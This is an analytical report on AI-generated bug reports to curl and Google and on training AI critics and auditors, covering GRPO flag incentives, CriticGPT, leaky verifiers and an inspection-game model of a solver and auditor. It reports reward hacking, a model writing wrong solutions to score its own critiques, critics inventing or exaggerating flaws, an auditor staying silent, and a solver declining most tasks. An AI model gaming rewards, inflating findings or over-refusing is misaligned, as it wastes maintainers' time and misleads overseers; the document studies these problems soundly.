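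Google was the largest company to scale back its bug bounties. Since 2022 it had paid for reports of flaws in the open-source software it releases, including the programming language Go. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and pointed researchers to its other programmes, including one that pays for security improvements. If Google had already stopped taking AI reports in March, as Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports, that ban doesn't seem to have kept them out.

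Google's statement came in the same month that Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, declared invented reports practically gone from curl. Google still paid for reports and curl had stopped, but this contrast doesn't show that paying led to more false reports, because Google didn't say what it meant by "not valid". curl rejects about 85% of its reports as claims of a security flaw, and many of the rejected reports describe real bugs. If Google counted every ordinary bug as invalid, its reports might have been no worse than curl's.

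### Real bugs, inflated claims

An accusation can be right about the fault and wrong about how serious it is. curl's bounty gave people a reason to exaggerate. Raising a flaw's rating from low to medium severity added about $2,000 to the reward, raising it from medium to high added nearly $2,500, and reporters lost nothing by arguing for a higher rating. An ordinary bug earned nothing unless the reporter persuaded the team that it was a security flaw. In 2024 Stenberg wrote that researchers normally rated a problem several degrees worse than his team did. The witnesses in eighteenth-century London who were paid only for a conviction on the full charge had a similar reason to press for it.

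A scan of curl in November 2026 is an example of bug reporting without a payout for each flaw reported. curl pays nobody for reports, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. A maintainer had enrolled the project in OSS Scanner, a service Anthropic uses to search important open-source code for flaws. On 5 November, the project received an automated email reporting 45 security vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. The email also listed 23 ordinary bugs, which the team left for later.

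In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) writes that the team confirmed five of the 45 reports as security flaws, all of low severity. It considered 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The last was completely wrong, because it flagged correct code and proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it described.

An earlier scan with Mythos, another Anthropic system, had a similar result on a smaller scale. It reported five flaws, and the team spent several hours on them (Stenberg, 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). One was a real vulnerability of low severity, one was an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covered.

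| Reports to curl | Security flaw | Ordinary bug | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty, 2019–2024 (477 reports) | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| Reports in 2026 | about 15% | about 43% | about 40% |
| Mythos scan (5 claims) | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| OSS Scanner (45 claims) | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The figures for 2026 come from different months, so that row is approximate. Still, OSS Scanner's reports were much more likely than those of human bounty hunters to identify a real fault (91% did), and slightly less likely to identify a security flaw, which is what they claimed to find (11% did). Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities.

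Some of the gap comes from the reviewers. Because so many reports were coming in, curl's maintainers had decided to be stricter about what counts as a low-severity flaw, so a few of the 36 bugs might have passed a year earlier. The maintainers also have reasons to reject reports, since each confirmed flaw means writing an advisory and publicly admitting that their program was vulnerable. But they handled all 45 reports in public, and anyone can object to a verdict. Even if the old standard had doubled the number of confirmed flaws, 35 of the 45 claims would still have been wrong.

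A scanner that isn't paid to exaggerate may still do so because it lacks the information to judge severity. Whether a bug is a security flaw depends on how people use the program, and Stenberg notes that many AI findings involve combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Human reporters make this mistake too. The people who build a scanner may also prefer to overrate bugs, because a missed flaw could embarrass them while an overrated bug mostly wastes somebody else's time. The model's training could also have rewarded exaggeration. Stenberg doesn't think Anthropic has officially said which model it uses, so an outsider would have difficulty checking this.

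Exaggeration can therefore occur without a bounty, although these scans can't show how much a bounty adds to it. Before 2025, curl's reporters were mostly human and paid, while its recent ones are unpaid and almost always use AI, so comparing the two groups can't separate the effect of the bounty from the effect of AI.

### When too many of the reports are good

Curl's reviewers are still busy even though the slop has disappeared. A good report takes hours or days to handle because somebody has to understand the problem, decide how serious it is and write the advisory, whereas a bad one used to take minutes. In May 2026 Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports, and that his wife had for the first time said she was concerned about his working hours. About ten reports a day arrived during one week in October, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026.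 At the rates he gave in 2025, that week's reports would need at least 105 hours of checking.

The team has tried several ways to limit the load, including accepting no security reports in July. Stenberg called the month a "summer of bliss" and said the maintainers had gone back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. As far as he could tell in August, nothing terrible had happened as a result, though he admitted it was too early to know whether attackers had gained from the break.

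Since 26 October, curl has also handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, a change Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*. Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share the work. However, attackers can read about a flaw before curl releases the fix. Some people worried that a researcher might mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly. Stenberg considered the risk low because people almost never understate a problem.

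He decided that ignoring all low-severity reports wouldn't work, because a reporter can appeal if curl rejects a report, and another organisation may then issue the CVE number. So curl can only be stricter about what it accepts as a real flaw.

An overloaded reviewer who raises the bar may also miss something important. For example, on 15 September Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner, the same tool that had overrated so many bugs, to find the first curl flaw that the team had rated high severity since October 2023. When someone uploaded a file to a malicious server, curl could keep using memory it had already released. The server could fill that memory with its own data and, in rare circumstances, make curl run the attacker's code. The report included everything the curl team needed to reproduce the attack. The team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward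 by two weeks to fix it.

If the report had arrived in July, the programme would not have been open. In November, when eleven of the scanner's 41 newly reported bugs were still unfixed, Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

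## What does a model learn when flags are its training reward?

A model could learn to overrate bugs, as OSS Scanner tends to, if its training rewarded it for raising flags. Developers train models called *critics* to find faults in other models' output, partly because people can't check all of it themselves.

### How scores change a critic

The developer gives the critic a question and an answer, and the critic writes several critiques of the answer. A person, a test or another model scores each critique. Reinforcement learning then makes the critic more likely to write critiques like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write ones like the low-scoring ones.

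In GRPO, a common algorithm that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron*, use to train models on maths and code, a score only counts relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how far apart the scores are. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely.

Suppose a critic earns 1 point for a true flag and nothing otherwise. It writes eight critiques of a faulty answer, and four of them flag it. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each flag gets an advantage of +1 and each critique without a flag gets −1. If the answer is sound, all eight critiques score 0 whether they flag it or not, and the critic doesn't change. Training therefore only pushes the critic towards flagging, even if 95% of the answers are sound. It can end up flagging everything, like the accuser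 who flagged all 1,000 outputs.

A penalty for false flags lets the critic learn from sound answers. But because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty makes no difference here. Four false flags in a group of eight get an advantage of −1 each, whether the penalty is a whole point or a hundredth of one. With either penalty, the critic learns to flag answers that are more likely than not to be faulty, whereas a human accuser would treat the two penalties very differently. A developer who wants to set the critic's threshold through the size of the penalty has to drop the division or compare scores across different answers.

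### Bugs that people planted

OpenAI built CriticGPT, an early critic for computer code, from a GPT-4 model. Its error rates are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) documents its training unusually well.

Contractors added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. OpenAI asked them to make sure that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. They then compared four critiques of the code, three by models and one based on their own description. For each critique, they recorded whether it found the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, whether it contained a nitpick or a "fake problem", and how good it was overall. OpenAI trained another model to predict the overall rankings and used its predictions as the critic's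 reward. An invented bug therefore lowered the critic's reward only as much as it lowered the rater's overall opinion of the critique.

Because the bugs were planted, raters could easily check whether a critique had found them. They agreed about this more often than about whether the critique contained nitpicks. But most of the training code contained a planted bug, so the critic had few examples of code it should have left alone.

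CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also produced far more nitpicks and invented bugs than people did, though fewer than ChatGPT. Contractors using CriticGPT invented fewer problems than the model alone but more than people alone.

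Among the models OpenAI tested, those that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. Length explains some of this, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. But training didn't always make the critic flag more. With reinforcement learning alone, CriticGPT had higher precision and lower recall than ChatGPT on natural errors. This may be because the raters disliked invented bugs.

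McAleese and colleagues could also adjust the balance after training, using a search method. They forced the critic to quote a piece of the code, which made it write a comment about that piece. It wrote four versions, the reward model picked the best two, and the critic extended those with further comments. After four rounds there were 28 critiques, and the method chose the one with the highest value of

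reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has five comments and a score of 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the shorter critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with a bonus of 0.3, the longer one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. OpenAI's standard setting produced four comments on average. The researchers didn't know whether that was the best balance for training other models, because testing this would have required a separate training run for each setting.

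### Rewarding correct approvals

A critic can also be rewarded for correctly judging that an answer has no errors. In *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to solve maths problems and to judge solutions. A critique earned 0.7 points if its verdict was right, whether it judged the solution correct or incorrect, and nothing if its verdict was wrong.

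This reward favors flagging any solution that is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If most solutions are wrong, as they were here, a model can still do well by flagging everything. So for each question, Yang and colleagues kept one correct solution and one wrong one for training. Their 7-billion-parameter model then judged 78.6% of test solutions correctly, compared with 74.9% when they picked the training solutions at random.

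They also tried unequal rewards. A reward of 0.8 for a correct flag and 0.6 for a correct approval should lower the threshold from 50% to 43%, and swapping the two should raise it to 57%. The critics' behavior changed in the expected directions. With the higher reward for flags, the critic seems to have approved fewer correct solutions but to have been right more often when it approved one.

In another version, the model judged its own solutions and earned rewards only for its critiques. It began to write wrong solutions and label all of them wrong. Yang and colleagues describe this as deliberate, but the training didn't directly reward wrong solutions, so the wrong solutions may have been a side effect. When correct solutions also earned rewards, training on the model's own solutions worked better than training on a fixed set.

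The mix of right and wrong examples can matter as much as the reward. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to check university-level proofs and measured its errors after each change.

| Stage | Invalid proofs caught | Valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the right verdict | 67.3% | 34.5% |
| Reward for the right explanation as well | 72.1% | 33.9% |
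| More proofs labelled by experts, mostly invalid | 79.8% | 43.2% |
| More correct proofs | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight checks, all of which must approve | 85.0% | 20.6% |

Rewarding the right verdict made the checker harsher on all proofs, so it caught more invalid ones but also rejected more valid ones. Adding difficult proofs that were mostly invalid increased these false flags. Adding about 1,200 valid proofs then cut false flags by more than half, and the checker caught only slightly fewer invalid proofs. The test used just 94 proofs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

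The final checker is more useful when more of the proofs are invalid. About 80% of its flags are correct if half of all proofs are invalid, but only about 18% are correct if 5% are invalid.

### Right verdicts for invented reasons

A critic can be right that an answer is wrong and still make a false accusation about what is wrong with it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, noticed that their training would reward this. Experts had given each proof a score s of 0, 0.5 or 1. The checker wrote an analysis, gave its own score s′, and earned

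1 − |s′ − s|

as long as it followed the required format. Suppose a proof has a fatal error in step 7, so the experts gave it 0. A checker that gives it 0 because of an imaginary error in step 2 gets the full reward.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the problems reported in an analysis exist and justify the score. They multiplied the checker's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis rated 0 received no reward. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the checker's scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality. The researchers had trained it on experts' ratings, which is some reason to trust it, but part of the gain may come from the checker learning to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

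This mistake isn't rare. In a larger test by Kong and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, rejected 73% of invalid proofs but gave an adequate explanation for only 55% of all invalid proofs. So about a quarter of its correct rejections came with wrong or incomplete reasons.

Another way to check a critique is to have a model revise its answer after reading it, and give the critic a higher reward if the revised answer is correct. *RefCritic* (2025) reports that critics trained with this kind of feedback became good at locating errors without labels for individual steps. Yang and colleagues added a similar reward to their existing one, worth up to 0.7 for a flag and 0.1 for an approval, and got better results on a set of maths problems.

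The new reward also reduces what the critic loses by flagging a correct solution. If the revised solution is still correct, the critic earns 0.7, compared with 0.8 for approving the original. Suppose the model fixes half of the wrong solutions that the critic flags and keeps 80% of the correct ones right despite a false flag. The critic then earns more on average by flagging any solution that is more than about 19% likely to be wrong. Without the extra reward, that threshold was 50%.

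But rewarding revisions alone can have the opposite effect. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic that became "overly conservative" and encouraged the other model not to change its answers. None of the three revision-based rewards tested did much to teach critics to tell right answers from wrong ones. If most first answers are right, a critic can do fairly well by leaving them all alone.

*ReCrit* (2026) gives different rewards depending on how the answer changes after criticism:

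| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Small reward | Large penalty |
| **First answer wrong** | Large reward | Small penalty |

The large penalty is meant to stop a model from giving up a right answer under pressure. The penalty for staying wrong is small because a large one might teach the model to change its answers blindly. A false flag that leaves a right answer unchanged still brings no penalty.

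*ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for detecting sarcasm in posts that combine text and images, and rewards feedback only if it leads to an improvement. A separate part of the reward deals with false flags. The critic gives each answer a score s, and receives s − 1 if the answer is right and 1 − s if it is wrong. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, flagging an answer with a 0 loses a point if the answer is right and gains one if it is wrong. Approving it with a 1 earns nothing either way, so the critic again does best to flag answers that are more than 50% likely to be wrong.

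### A reviewer for working programmers

OpenAI later trained a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, wanted its comments to maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The formula includes the harm to other people that a bounty hunter ignores. OpenAI accepted missing some bugs to reduce false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

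Human raters found that the trained reviewer made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments than GPT-5 did with a default prompt and access only to the proposed change. Training explains only part of the difference, because GPT-5 also raised fewer false alarms when it could see the rest of the code and run it. Missing information may have been part of the problem with OSS Scanner too.

Inside OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate isn't the same as precision, because a programmer may ignore a true comment about something trivial, or make a harmless change because it is easier than arguing.

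Trębacz and colleagues think a critic can be more suspicious when its job is to train a model that writes code, since nobody has to read every false alarm. But they warn that the model being trained may then learn to write overly cautious code. In that case, the false flags still harm the people who use the code.

### Reviewers that accept wrong claims

Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of a sound answer, and the reviewer mistakenly accepts one false flag. Because success is rare in this group, GRPO gives that flag a large advantage of about +2.6, while the other seven critiques get −0.4 each. If the reviewer's mistakes are random, a different false claim benefits each time, and the effects may largely cancel out. If the reviewer always accepts the same false claim, such as that a program fails to check its input, training repeatedly pushes the critic towards that claim.

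When most flags are false, a stricter reviewer can be better even if it rejects more true flags. If one flag in ten is true, a reviewer that accepts 90% of true flags and 10% of false ones gives half its rewards to false flags, while one that accepts 80% of true flags and 2% of false ones gives them about 18%. *OS-Themis* (2026) makes this argument about critics that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. It adds that the critic must still reward enough of the agent's successes for the agent to learn.

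Automatic tests make persistent mistakes too. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audited widely used programs that check answers to maths problems and found that their reliability varied by 41 percentage points, mostly because of how they handled blank spaces. The audit also found a consistent error in one checker, which accepted wrong answers depending on the size of the number.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested what such errors do in training, with the main analyses fixed in advance. Two groups of 1.5-billion-parameter models trained on the same 250 programming tasks. One group was rewarded for passing the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a newer set of about 105 per task.

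The weak tests accepted many programs that the stronger tests rejected. Of 2,821 such programs, about 48% contained real bugs. The mistakes were concentrated in tasks that a quick check before training had already identified as having weak tests. But the models trained on weak tests did only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks, and the gap was probably no larger than 0.75 points. The share of wrongly rewarded programs didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. The weak tests seem to have rewarded existing errors without teaching the models to look for more. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Zhang stresses that the experiment covered only 400 training steps and that results might differ with larger models or longer training.

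When Chen and colleagues added problems with weak tests to their training set, accuracy on new problems suddenly dropped partway through training. They suspect the model had learned to ignore unusual cases or to use slow, brute-force methods that the weak tests didn't catch. When they tried problems whose tests might reject correct programs, the model stopped improving early. But they added new problems rather than changing the tests on the same ones, so something else about those problems may have contributed. Zhang's comparison isolates the effect of the tests better, although it used smaller models than Chen and colleagues' 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones.

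Both experiments rewarded models for writing programs, so applying the results to flags is an inference. Critics may be more likely to learn to exploit their reward. A model can earn the reward on a coding task by writing a correct solution, without exploiting a weak test. But a critic rewarded only for accepted flags can score on a sound answer only by getting a false flag past the reviewer.

### Accusations that convince the judge

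An accusation can persuade a person or a model, but not a test. When the reviewer can't check a claim, the reward depends on how convincing it is. McAleese and colleagues warn that style affects people's preferences and that contractors may struggle to check a critique that makes obscure claims. In one of their samples, CriticGPT found a real security hole in a short program and then exaggerated several lesser problems. A rater who had confirmed the security hole might well have believed the exaggerated claims too.

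Another of their results could partly reflect persuasion. They had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, another contractor read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Contractors who reviewed flawless-rated answers without a critique gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. CriticGPT probably found problems that people had missed, but the contractors read its accusations before they decided.

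A better test needs a correct answer that doesn't depend on opinion. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to difficult programming problems, where one solution passed all the tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect that this critic was too weak, because they had generated many solutions to find pairs this hard but let the critic write only one critique of each. Still, a critic that helps people list more bugs may not help them choose the better program.

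Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them, might make persuasion more useful because each model has a reason to expose the other's false claims. McAleese and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Khan and others in which judges answered multiple-choice questions about short stories they hadn't read, and were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. McAleese and colleagues consider this a "toy setting", and the result doesn't necessarily apply to a lone critic, which has no opponent with a reason to attack its false claims.

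Other evidence is less encouraging. Zhang cites work by Zhou (2026) in which models trained to get high scores from an AI judge received inflated scores when the judge had no correct answer to compare with theirs. The same inflation appeared without training when Zhou generated many answers and kept the ones the judge rated highest.

Judging a critique of a proof is much easier with a reliable analysis to compare it with. Kong and colleagues found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model accepted 61% of invalid proofs when it checked them by itself. When they used it as the reviewer in training, it compared each critique with an expert's analysis of the same proof and agreed with human experts 96.7% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks differ, but a model that often accepts invalid proofs can apparently still be a good reviewer if it is told what is wrong with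 them. Kong and colleagues needed people with PhD-level training in mathematics to write the analyses, so the method is hard to extend to problems that experts can't solve.

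## Does a higher reward for catching misconduct reduce misconduct?

A critic's reward can also change how the accused model behaves. If both are in training, the model that writes the answers may make fewer mistakes when the critic catches more of them, which leaves the critic fewer to catch. Economists have studied the same problem between police and offenders since the 1960s. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the economists' methods to a solver, which answers questions, and an auditor, which decides whether to flag the answers. In the paper, "incentive" means only that training makes a behaviour more likely.

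### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Neither knows the other's choice, and each check subtracts from the checker's payoff. In the simplest version that Agarwal and colleagues use, checking and flagging are the same act. The auditor can't tell good answers from bad ones by looking, so it sends some of them to a procedure that is always correct. If an answer it sends is good, the auditor has raised a false flag.

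| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| r_A | Solver's reward if its answer is good or nobody checks it | 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if a check shows that its answer is bad | −1 |
| Ω | Solver's extra reward for a bad answer, caught or not | 0.5 |
| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a bad answer | 1 |
| r_fp | Auditor's penalty for flagging a good answer | 0.5 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any check | 0.1 |

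Ω stands for anything in the rest of the training that favours misconduct, such as raters who may prefer a confident wrong answer to an admission of ignorance.

Let g be the share of answers that are good and c the share that the auditor checks. A good answer always earns the solver r_A. A bad one earns r_A + Ω if nobody checks it and r_M + Ω if the auditor does. The solver's gain from behaving well is therefore

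c(r_A − r_M) − Ω

and the auditor's gain from checking an answer is

r_catch − r_audit − g(r_catch + r_fp)

If the solver always behaved well, the auditor would lose by checking. But if the auditor never checked, the solver would do better to misbehave. The only equilibrium, a pair of behaviours that neither player can improve on by changing alone, is a mixture that makes both gains zero:

g = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

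c = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

With the example's numbers, 60% of answers are good and the auditor checks 25% of all answers. Oddly, the solver's behaviour depends only on the auditor's rewards, and the auditor's behaviour only on the solver's. This follows from the lone accuser's threshold rule. At these rewards, flagging an answer raises the auditor's expected reward only if the answer is more than 40% likely to be bad, so the solver can misbehave 40% of the time before the auditor has a reason to check everything.

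The next table changes one reward at a time and gives the results for 100 answers.

| | Good answers | Checks | False flags | Bad answers caught | Bad answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 60 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| r_catch raised to 3 | 83 | 25 | 21 | 4 | 13 |
| r_fp raised to 1 | 45 | 25 | 11 | 14 | 41 |
| r_M lowered to −4 | 60 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 36 |

Tripling the reward for a catch cuts bad answers from 40 to 17, so a higher reward reduces misconduct in this game. A payer who looked only at the auditor's record might not notice. The auditor checks as often as before, but with fewer bad answers to find, its catches fall by more than half and its precision drops from 40% to 17%.

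Doubling the penalty for false flags reduces them from 15 to 11, but it also makes the auditor less willing to flag answers, and more than half of the answers are then bad. To double the penalty without reducing good behaviour, the payer would also have to raise the reward for a catch to 1.75.

In the model, punishing the solver more harshly doesn't change how often it misbehaves. The auditor just checks less, so more bad answers get through. Agarwal and colleagues point out that this is an old result, the "paradox of penalties". They also cite laboratory experiments in which people did inspect less when punishments were harsher, but potential offenders reacted to the punishment more than the equilibrium predicts. Punishment matters in the model too if it starts out too small. When Ω is larger than r_A − r_M, the solver gains by misbehaving even if the auditor checks every answer, and no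 reward for the auditor can change that.

These percentages describe a balance that two models in training may never reach. If good behaviour rises to 70%, each check loses the auditor 0.15 on average, so training makes it check less. Once it checks fewer than 25% of answers, bad answers earn the solver more reward than good ones, and it produces more of them. When good behaviour drops to 50%, each check gains the auditor 0.15 on average, so training makes it check more. The two rates can cycle around the equilibrium indefinitely. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the equilibrium is not in general a "stable attractor", and that adjusting the models' parameters may be unable to produce it at all. They therefore suggest changing the rewards as the models change.

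### Letting the enforcer keep the fine

The case for rewarding catches goes back to Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. In a passage quoted by *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), they preferred a way of motivating enforcers that "rewards success" to one that punishes corruption and other signs of weak enforcement. They went further and proposed letting private individuals and firms investigate crimes, prosecute the offenders and keep the fines, as Landes and Posner (1974) describe in *The Private Enforcement of Law*. An enforcer who lost a case would have to pay the defendant's legal costs.

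In the inspection game, this plan raises both the reward for a catch and the penalty for a false flag. If r_catch is 3 and r_fp is 1, the rate of good behaviour is 72.5%, still higher than the original 60%. Letting the officer keep the fine also protects against bribery. An offender who faces a $1,000 fine will pay at most $1,000 to escape it, and an officer who earns $1,000 by reporting him has no reason to take less.

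Landes and Posner modelled many firms competing for the fines. Each firm is too small to affect the number of offences noticeably, so it ignores its own effect on crime, but together the firms deter offenders. In their model, raising the fine always increases the chance that an offender is convicted, because each conviction earns more. The number of convictions can rise or fall, because there may be far fewer offenders to convict.

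They object that private enforcers would enforce the law too much. Suppose an offence causes $100 of harm and the state catches one offender in ten. It might set the fine at $1,000, so that offenders expect to pay $100 on average. The high fine lets the state spend less on police. But a private enforcer who can keep the fine will spend up to $1,000 to catch someone who did $100 of harm. Raising the fine therefore leads private firms to catch a larger share of offenders, when a public agency could choose to catch fewer.

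This problem arises when the same amount is both the offender's punishment and the enforcer's reward. A developer who trains a solver and an auditor can set their rewards separately. Medicare's contingency fees are closer to the case that worried Landes and Posner, because the auditor earns a share of what the hospital loses.

### If the auditor moves first

Agarwal and colleagues also cite the economist Luciano Andreozzi, who found in 2004 that rewarding police officers can increase crime. In his version of the inspection game, the inspector first commits to a rate of checking, and potential offenders see that rate before they decide whether to offend.

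A similar reversal occurs if the auditor also loses 1 point for every bad answer it misses and can announce how often it will check. If the announced rate is slightly above 25%, the solver gives only good answers, and the auditor loses about 0.15 points per answer by checking them. If the rate is slightly below 25%, the solver gives only bad answers. With a reward of 1 per catch, the auditor then loses 0.525 points per answer, so it does better to deter misconduct. With a reward of 3, it loses only 0.025 points per answer, so it does better to let the misconduct continue.

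| Who commits first | Good answers, reward of 1 | Good answers, reward of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 76% | 87% |
| Solver | 76% | 87% |
| Auditor | 100% | 0% |

A higher reward reduces misconduct when the auditor takes the solver's behaviour as given, but can increase it when the auditor knows that checking will deter the misconduct it is rewarded for catching. The change from 100% to nothing is abrupt because every answer in the example is equally tempting to get wrong. If some temptations were stronger than others, the change would be more gradual. In the second row, where the solver commits first, it misbehaves just rarely enough to make checking unprofitable, so the auditor never checks and every bad answer gets through.

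In this example, an auditor that loses nothing by missing bad answers would never choose to deter misconduct, however small its reward, because it earns only when misconduct occurs. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* makes a similar argument about a single enforcer paid per detection. A government may not be able to get this enforcer to monitor intensively, because the enforcer expects strong deterrence to reduce its revenue. Competition helps, because if one firm spares offenders today to have more of them tomorrow, its rivals can catch them instead.

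A payer that cares about bad answers rather than bounties could instead fix the rate of checking. In the example, having a salaried inspector check a random 26% of answers is enough to deter bad ones. But Leshem and Tabbach model an enforcer who can either commit to a rate in advance or wait and match the checking to the actual level of misconduct. They find that committing isn't always better for the enforcer, and that its value depends on how strongly each side responds to the other.

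A model in training is unlikely to be in the position of Andreozzi's inspector if its reward depends only on the answers in front of it, because it can't gain from what the solver does in later rounds. A company paid per flag can consider how its actions will affect later requests. In Medicare's AI programme, one company reviews the requests in each state. If that company published exactly what it wanted to see, it might receive fewer requests that it could profitably deny. There is no evidence that any of these companies has kept its requirements vague for this reason, but competing reviewers would have less to gain from doing so.

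### When the verdict can be wrong

So far every check has ended in a correct verdict. Agarwal and colleagues also consider a judge that makes mistakes. If it condemns 90% of the bad answers it sees and 10% of the good ones, the solver's gain from behaving well becomes

c × (0.9 − 0.1) × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

The auditor now has to check 31% of answers, rather than 25%, to deter misconduct. False verdicts weaken deterrence because good answers can also be condemned. If the judge condemned good and bad answers equally often, the solver would have no reason to behave well, however often the auditor checked.

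A large reward has a different effect with this judge. It ends misconduct, but it also makes every successful accusation false. Even if every answer is good, a flag has a 10% chance of success, so the auditor gains by flagging everything once the reward for a catch exceeds 5.5 points. The solver then always behaves well because the auditor checks every answer. The payer has to fund all of these checks, and the judge condemns one answer in ten even though every answer is good.

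The inspection game also leaves out how carefully the auditor investigates. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* models this for police officers, who can face penalties for wrongful arrests. Raising those penalties can reduce the number of innocent people arrested but increase crime, as in the game. But if the penalties are very weak, officers investigate badly, which also weakens deterrence. Making officers more accountable can then reduce both crime and false convictions. So whether a penalty for false flags protects wrongdoers depends on whether the auditor responds by staying silent or by investigating more carefully.

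### A test with two coding models

Agarwal and colleagues changed the rewards during training, using two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model with 7 billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The other, the auditor, read the program and either stayed silent or wrote one test that the program should fail if it had a bug. A separate set of tests determined whether the program was correct.

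They scored each result by how much a payer would like it: 1 for a correct program that the auditor didn't flag, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false flag and −1 for a missed bug. These scores were separate from the training rewards. In each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, trained the solver with the auditor fixed, and then trained the auditor with the solver fixed. It more often chose the sets that had recently led to high scores, but kept trying the others.

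| Training | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.619 |
| Adaptive rewards | 0.286 |
| One fixed set of detailed rewards | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards of 0 or 1 | 0.608 |
| Solver alone | 0.622 |

Adaptive rewards cut wrong programs by 52% compared with the best of the alternatives. With the fixed detailed rewards, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time by about the middle of training. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as an inspection game, in which a better solver leaves the auditor too little reason to check. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of samples on the test tasks were still wrong programs. The auditor also lost 2 points for an invalid test, twice what it gained from a catch, and lost nothing by explicitly declining to flag a buggy program. Silence may have been the safer choice for an auditor that often wrote bad tests.

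The solver trained with adaptive rewards made fewer errors partly because it declined more often. That alone would not be impressive, since a solver trained without an auditor and given 0.1 points for declining was wrong in only 1% of samples by declining 97.5% of the time. But the adaptive solver was more selective about what it declined. It failed 86% of the tasks it had declined when forced to answer them, compared with 58% of all tasks.

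It did less well on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that it hadn't trained on. Its share of wrong programs was still lower than that of the model with rewards of 0 or 1 (0.57 against 0.84), but it declined so often that it solved fewer problems than that model and scored lower overall than the untrained model. The balance it had learned between answering and declining didn't suit the new problems.

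Each variant was trained only once. The paper's error bars show how much the results might vary with other tasks, but not whether a second training run would give similar results. The controller used all eight sets of rewards about equally, between 8 and 11 times each, and rated them nearly the same at the end. Perhaps switching between rewards helped more than the controller's choice of which to use. A comparison with rewards picked at random would help settle this, but none of the alternatives switched rewards.

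Most of the gains seem to come from the solver. The final solver scored 0.176 with an untrained auditor, not far below the 0.213 it scored with the auditor it had trained with. It scored highest with an auditor from round 22, which suggests that later training did little to improve the auditor. When the solver revised its programs after reading the auditor's tests, it fixed 10 wrong programs and broke 13 correct ones.

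The experiment doesn't directly test whether a higher reward for catches reduces misconduct. The reward for a catch varied between 0.75 and 1.7 points across the eight sets, but the other rewards changed too. The experiment is better evidence that a developer can't choose the solver's rewards and the auditor's rewards separately.

### More than one auditor

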